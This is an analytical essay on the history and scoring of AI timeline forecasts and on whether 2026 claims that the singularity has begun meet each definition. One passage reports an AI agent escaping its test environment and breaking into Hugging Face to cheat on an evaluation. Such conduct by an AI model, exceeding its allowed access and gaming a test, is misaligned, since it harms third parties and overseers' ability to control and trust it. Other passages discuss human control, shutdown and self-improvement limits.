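Researchers have been guessing when advanced AI will arrive since the 1950s. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists similar misses. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Simon and Allen Newell had also forecast in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

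Estimating how often such forecasts fail requires a sample that isn't limited to failures. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those 95 dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open.

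Forecasters may keep placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away because that is near enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will check. But an honest forecaster could also give the same answer for decades. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year will always put the even-chance date 20 years ahead. At that rate, the chance of seeing no human-level AI between 1965 and 2025 was about one in eight, which is low but not absurdly so. This reasoning doesn't justify Simon's forecast, because he gave no probability and wrote as if he were certain.

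### The researcher surveys

Surveys ask many people the same question, which avoids the problem of collecting only striking predictions. The table gives the dates by which AI researchers thought there was an even chance of human-level AI. The surveys defined human-level AI slightly differently.

| Survey | Respondents | Even-chance date | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 2040–2050 | About 30 |
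| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | Researchers not surveyed before | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 24 |

The forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then shifted 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Some individuals did change their forecasts during the stable period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, also followed up with people who had answered in 2016. Their even-chance date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

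In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The forecast for that reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence.

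The gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. However, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves.

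*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), offers one explanation, which is that full automation also requires economic deployment, and that takes time. But the survey told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the order of the questions is a likelier cause. Before forecasting full automation, people asked about occupations had to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a specific difficult job probably brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

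The dates also depend on how they are calculated. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. As Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, turning these into a single curve requires fitting a distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions. Both steps involve judgement. For example, a respondent might give 10 percent for 20 years ahead and 30 percent for 50. If the probability keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 50 percent after 80 years. If it levels off at 45 percent, it never reaches 50. A date as distant as 2116 therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. The 2047 date depends less on this choice, but quoting it alone still leaves out the other answer to nearly the same question.

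### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but the dates for many forecasts of smaller milestones have passed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the four-month debate that Karger and colleagues organised, included several such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored them in 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened by the middle of that year.

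| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, about ten years too late, and the specialists' was 2030, about five years too late. These four surprises are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because the same general progress in language models caused them all. The specialists were also more accurate only on subjects like this one. Across all the questions that had been resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

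The scores also didn't settle the tournament's main disagreement, which was over the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Specialists had put it at 3 percent and superforecasters at 0.38 percent. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had little relation to how much danger they saw.

Later forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best AI system would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. The best system had already solved 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most other forecasters had predicted even slower progress than Todd.

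Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given only a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The 2027 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the 2040 forecast gets 0.16. Todd's forecast was 7 percent by December 2027.

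The wording of a question can still decide whether it counts as settled. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. That date could still prove right for journal publication, even though the mathematics arrived nine years earlier.

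Not every forecaster underestimated the pace of change. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. The best-known forecast of rapid progress was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to 75 percent. However, the scenario underestimated company revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

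### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it would slow partway back to the older trend. He had also misread percentages. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in six months and keeps doubling, it reaches 32 percent 18 months later. Someone who expects another 2 points every six months will forecast 10 percent for that date.

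A different mistake, which Ascher would have called assumption drag, affected forecasts based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when a developer could afford it. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they were close on both spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that better algorithms would make computing power go 30 percent further each year. The true figure was about 200 percent, which over five years gives a 243-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Cotra's estimate had come mainly from one study of a single image-recognition task.

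### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, had already moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows that the scenario's authors moved their forecasts later during 2025.

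The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident.

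Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone a 50 percent chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

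Their main evidence is a report by METR, from which they infer that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Their August model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They therefore tried several other ways of dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
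| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The four dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence, because they rely heavily on data about one company. METR's estimate was also imprecise. Its central estimate was that all causes combined had doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, but it would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, there would be little speedup for the August model to account for.

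Other forecasters gave similar dates that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also drew on the METR report and wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Because Cotra and the AI Futures Project were both reacting to that report, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

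### What repeated revision says about calibration

A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to be more confident next year has a reason to be more confident now. So the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal today's probability.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can revise downwards more often than upwards. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30 percent chance of reaching some milestone by 2030. Next year there is a one in three chance of good evidence, which would raise the figure to 50 percent, and a two in three chance of weak evidence, which would lower it to 20. The average is still 30, but the forecaster will usually make a small downward revision. Three large upward revisions in a row would be a warning sign, because at those odds they should happen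 only one time in 27.

By this standard, the record since 2022 looks bad, but less bad than a list of ever-earlier dates suggests. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all moved the same way. But the people behind these forecasts had all watched the same chatbots improve, so the agreement may reflect one or two large surprises that many people shared. Anyone who assumed that the next revision would be earlier would also have been wrong about the researchers recontacted in 2019 and the AI Futures Project in 2025.

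Milestones that arrive early are better evidence of miscalibration than revised forecasts are. When specialists assign four results an average probability of 25 percent and all four occur, they were probably too cautious about AI progress in general. That is a reason to forecast human-level AI earlier than the dates in the 2023 survey, though it doesn't show how many years earlier. Forecasters can also overcorrect. If a forecast made in November 2026 gives a date of 2027, later revisions can move that date only slightly earlier but any number of years later.

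### Is the disagreement about AI or about history?

Fisher and Severini divide people in the debate over AI into "transformationalists", who expect it to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three broader questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period it makes sense to predict technology, and what path technological change takes in the long run. People answer these questions with metaphors and general pictures of history, so more evidence may not bring the camps together. Computer scientists have no special authority on these questions.

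Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

But a view of history doesn't usually change in a year, and the 2023 survey's median moved by 13. The AI Futures Project moved its dates in less than three months because of a measurement. Experience of the technology seems to matter as well. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with staff at Anthropic. A Nobel-level discovery by AI by 2030 seemed likely to 39 percent of the public and 91 percent of the staff. Among people who used AI at work, 26 percent of the public and 59 percent of the staff said that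 it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Yet in both groups, expecting AI to do more of one's own job went with expecting higher unemployment, and to a very similar degree. The two groups differed mostly about what AI would be able to do. (Anthropic's staff also chose to work there and have a financial interest in its success, so experience may not be the whole explanation.)

Forecasters' views of history probably explain their initial forecasts better than their revisions. These views may also affect whether the forecasts come true. Fisher and Severini note that people who think transformative AI is inevitable have a reason to race to build it first, which would make its arrival more likely.

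### RAND's advice, 62 years later

RAND's panels supplied dates in 1964, but the 2026 report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted under human direction, advises planners not to optimise around any date. It recommends using forecasts to identify futures that are plausible, very important and hard to handle, then preparing for those. Military planners already treat a war over Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

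Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which observations would force a change of plan, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Independent bodies should test AI systems continuously, because annual assessments would come too late if progress were fast. Forecasters should say how their dates would change under different policies, since a government can't decide what to do from a 20 percent probability alone.

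This is sounder than the 1964 approach for this subject, because two wordings of a question can produce dates 69 years apart. But planners still need probabilities. They can't prepare for every plausible future, and choosing among them requires at least a rough idea of which are likelier. As RAND's researchers argued in 1964, any such choice relies on a forecast.

Triggers also work only if there is time to act on them. If superintelligence came a year after AI had automated half of AI research, a government that needed two years to pass a law would be a year late. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the heads of the AI companies are right that human-level AI is one to four years away, events may overtake much of the preparation they describe.

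## Claims that the singularity has begun, tested against each definition

People can already test a claim that the singularity has begun, unlike a forecast of superintelligence for 2027. The right test depends on what the speaker meant by "singularity".

### What Altman and Musk said

In June 2025, a year before the headlines of July 2026, Sam Altman wrote in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The essay never defines the singularity, and much of it conflicts with the usual definitions. It describes superintelligence as close, which means it had not yet arrived. It describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is the reason Kelly and Felten gave for doubting that the curve has a special point. It also expects people to remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". Of the four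 families of definition, the essay is compatible only with unpredictability, since Altman found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035.

Altman was more definite in an interview published on 25 July 2026 on the podcast Relentless, under the title "How to Start a Startup" (Morse, 2026, *Sam Altman*). "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, and added, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported both remarks. Altman does not explain in either remark what the moment consists of.

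His statement of 6 December is hard to reconcile with July's, because it puts the singularity in the future. He said on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that "the SF crowd", meaning San Francisco, was right that the singularity was about to arrive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He also came closer to defining it when he said he wanted a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that, in the words Sanders quotes, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". That suggests a loss of predictability that has not yet happened and that people could delay.

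In January 2026, Elon Musk told the Moonshots podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). LaPresse adds that this is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. But The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reports that at Davos the same month, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, in 2027. If the singularity requires AI to surpass people, his claim that we have already entered it contradicts his own forecast.

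At the end of January, Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, cautions that people may have written or prompted Moltbook's most sensational posts. In July, Musk based his claim instead on AI being "already superhuman at many things", a remark quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The remark is true but sets a low bar, since computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades.

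Other executives were more careful. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the talk as "made up" (Coleman, 2026, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which does not imply a turning point.

### Marcus's reply, and what has happened since

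Marcus went through several definitions of the singularity and argued that AI satisfied none of them. That is much harder to rebut than an argument based only on the definition that suited him.

One definition requires technology to have grown beyond human control. Marcus wrote that people can still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. The obvious counterexample came that July, when an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had launched the test without the company's ordinary safeguards, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, added that the models were pursuing a task people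 had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

These are good reasons to think that people had not permanently lost control. They offer less reassurance that people exercise that control well, because nobody at OpenAI had meant the models to attack another company. Marcus concedes that AI is poorly controlled but says this is not new.

Later events support his view of who sets the pace. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that on 30 November Amodei postponed the initial training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could get longer.

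But one company can delay only its own models. When Marcus says "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off", he assumes that everyone could agree to do it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If he is right, nobody controls the overall pace, even though each developer controls its own machines. Some people would call that a loss of control, though arms races had the same feature long before AI.

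Two of Marcus's other points still hold. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, as they do in Kurzweil's description of the singularity, and the age of abundance that Musk promises has not arrived. Marcus also cites employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This is fair evidence that AI couldn't do those jobs in full, but it doesn't show what AI could do in research.

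He said the least about foresight. He doubted that people had lost the ability to see ahead, but supported this with little more than an entrepreneur's post. He said the most about superintelligence, where the evidence has changed the most.

### Superintelligence

Marcus started from Good's ultraintelligent machine. By his count, existing systems could do at most two of his ten tasks for an AI equal to the best humans, and he called the idea that AI had surpassed that level "laughable".

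OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came out in September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with Alpöge guiding the approach, and a computer has checked every step. These results bear directly on two tasks on Marcus's list: turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help. If Marcus now accepted that AI had done both, and neither was among the two he had already accepted, six of the ten tasks would remain, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

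The proofs show that AI can match or beat the best people at some of the hardest work in mathematics, but the definition covers practically every field. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof at once, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and keep the one that works. Sanders notes that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are limited.

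In an article republished by Mapping Ignorance as *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), Riemer and Peter point out a different failing of current AI. Training fixes a language model's internal parameters, which then stay the same while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards, whereas a human burglar would have learned from the experience. This is a real gap between today's systems and a superintelligence, but it is much weaker support for Riemer and Peter's further claim that AI cannot improve itself. In Good's process a machine designs its successor, which it can do without changing itself.

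The people with the most reason to announce superintelligence have not done so. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", which implies that some domains remain. Even after its large revision that month, the AI Futures Project still places AI that beats top experts at virtually everything in the future.

### Growth and acceleration

If the singularity means infinite growth, it has not begun. No measured quantity has become infinite, and American output is growing far more slowly than the 20 percent a year that Nordhaus chose as his threshold. The serious question is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and whether that acceleration causes further acceleration.

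The most striking evidence is that pretraining loss has been falling faster. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the company's own codebase. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

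A sevenfold change in this number is not a sevenfold change in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR observed on 5 December that two broad measures of capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

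The break also doesn't show that AI caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did most of the work, and the company then caught up quickly because it had spare computing power.

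The loss data so far cannot show which explanation is right, but data from the next year or two may. If the loss is falling faster because researchers are working through a backlog of old ideas, the fall should slow again when the backlog runs out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling at this rate or faster.

A similar dispute surrounds Anthropic. In late 2026, a post on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) compared each company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If the second doubling had built on the first, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. They are improving only about twice as fast, so Anthropic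 may simply have made the same gain as OpenAI a year later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the matter for outsiders. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the choice of experiments, gives more direct evidence that AI can do research. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That growth is very fast but only exponential, because the doubling time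 is fixed. Choosing experiments is also only one part of research, and a laboratory that chose them perfectly would still have to wait for the results.

Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 gives contrary evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. If those changes took as much human time as before and the other 12 percent took none, programmers would complete only about 14 percent more changes in the same time. The true gain could be far larger, because steering a change may take much less time than writing it.

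In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true, although they seem to conflict. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need a great deal of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The situation may also have changed within two months, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting a product.

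AI systems are therefore helping to build their successors, which is enough to meet the loosest definitions of self-improvement. Full recursive self-improvement has not begun. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Amodei's November proposals include speed limits to prevent such self-improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would also set a minimum time between generations of its models, limiting them to 26 rounds of improvement a year. The models could still improve at an enormous rate, but no finite-time singularity could occur at Anthropic while the rule lasted.

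### Unpredictability

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test based on predictability. As long as simple scaling rules keep predicting how well AI systems perform, AI is developing like other technologies. If those rules failed abruptly across many domains, that would be evidence of a singularity.

OpenAI's loss data contain one such failure. Extending the old trend from February 2026 predicts a fall of about 0.017 by November, but the new trend gives 0.12. Forecasts about famous mathematical problems were wrong too, by decades. The failures are all within AI and mathematics. But METR found no break in the broader capability measures, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

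They also don't show that forecasting has got worse. AI's Olympiad gold medal had already surprised superforecasters who made their predictions in 2022, so large errors about AI were not new in 2026. To find a shrinking prediction horizon, researchers would have to compare forecasts made over the same time span in different years, for example one-year forecasts from 2022, 2024 and 2026, on similar questions and check whether the forecasts' advantage over a baseline had fallen.

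Altman's forecasts are slight evidence against a general loss of foresight. In his 2025 essay, Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and it did. In December 2026 he told interviewers that he couldn't confidently predict 2029. He also thought the order of coming inventions would be "very unpredictable", although "the trend seems certain". Popper's critics made the same distinction between the rate of progress and its content, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't show that a turning point has passed.

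### Adaptive capacity

According to Axios, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology executive at Google, wrote in August that nobody had designed our political, economic and legal institutions to cope with such rapid progress in AI. That is probably true, but it was also true of electricity. Makrehchi suggests that AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt to it within years, and that a break is more likely if it overwhelms them within months. This test leaves out institutions that struggle for several years and never catch up. A growing backlog in many fields would be better evidence of a break.

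Mathematics has a large backlog of unchecked AI proofs, and the people who test AI may be falling behind as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. By its own account, Anthropic needed time for its precautions to catch up. Its main stated reasons for delaying the training of its next model were the model's security and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend.

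The delay also shows that people can respond to a backlog by slowing the change. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to make this a rule. Developers would set limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. That would tie the pace of change to one part of adaptive capacity, but every leading developer would have to follow the rule.

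The evidence from employment is ambiguous. Companies that rehire staff have corrected a mistake fairly quickly, which suggests they can adapt. But they made the mistake by acting on what they expected AI to do, which is the problem Pedersen noticed. Nobody has measured backlogs across enough fields to say whether society as a whole is falling behind.

### Verdicts for December 2026

The table separates two claims about self-improvement because the evidence for them differs so much.

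| Definition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quantity grows to infinity | None | Every measured quantity is finite, and economic growth is ordinary | False |
| AI helps to build its successors | AI writes code and chooses experiments well | People still steer most of the work | True |
| AI's progress speeds itself up without further human effort | OpenAI's loss is falling seven times faster | Other capability measures show no matching break, and human research may explain it | Not shown |
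| AI surpasses the best people in practically every field | Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs | Most of Marcus's tasks, slow progress wherever experiments are slow | False |
| The future has become unpredictable | Large errors about mathematics and loss | Good forecasts elsewhere, and equally large errors before 2026 | Not shown |
| Change exceeds adaptive capacity | Unchecked proofs, Anthropic's delay | Developers can still slow down, and employers have reversed mistakes | True in places, unknown overall |
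| People merge with AI | None | Nobody has made such a merger | False |

Altman and Marcus can therefore both be right. The singularity has begun if the term means that AI has started to contribute to its own improvement, but not if it means the arrival of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

If "the singularity happens bit by bit", as Altman wrote in 2025, its date depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose AI did 10 percent of a company's research in 2024 and its share rises by 15 percentage points every year. Someone who sets the threshold at half of the research will date the singularity to 2027, and someone who sets it at all of the research will date it to 2030. Eden's definition gives no date, because it requires a discontinuity and no year in this example differs sharply from the one before.

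Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that under Altman's gradual version, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Without a threshold, no observation would count against the claim. Saying "it has begun" also usually implies that the change will lead to superintelligence or some other turning point, which nobody can confirm by looking at the present. In the growth model with a three-month floor, the histories with and without a singularity were identical for almost four years, so anyone who announced the singularity during that time would have been making a forecast.
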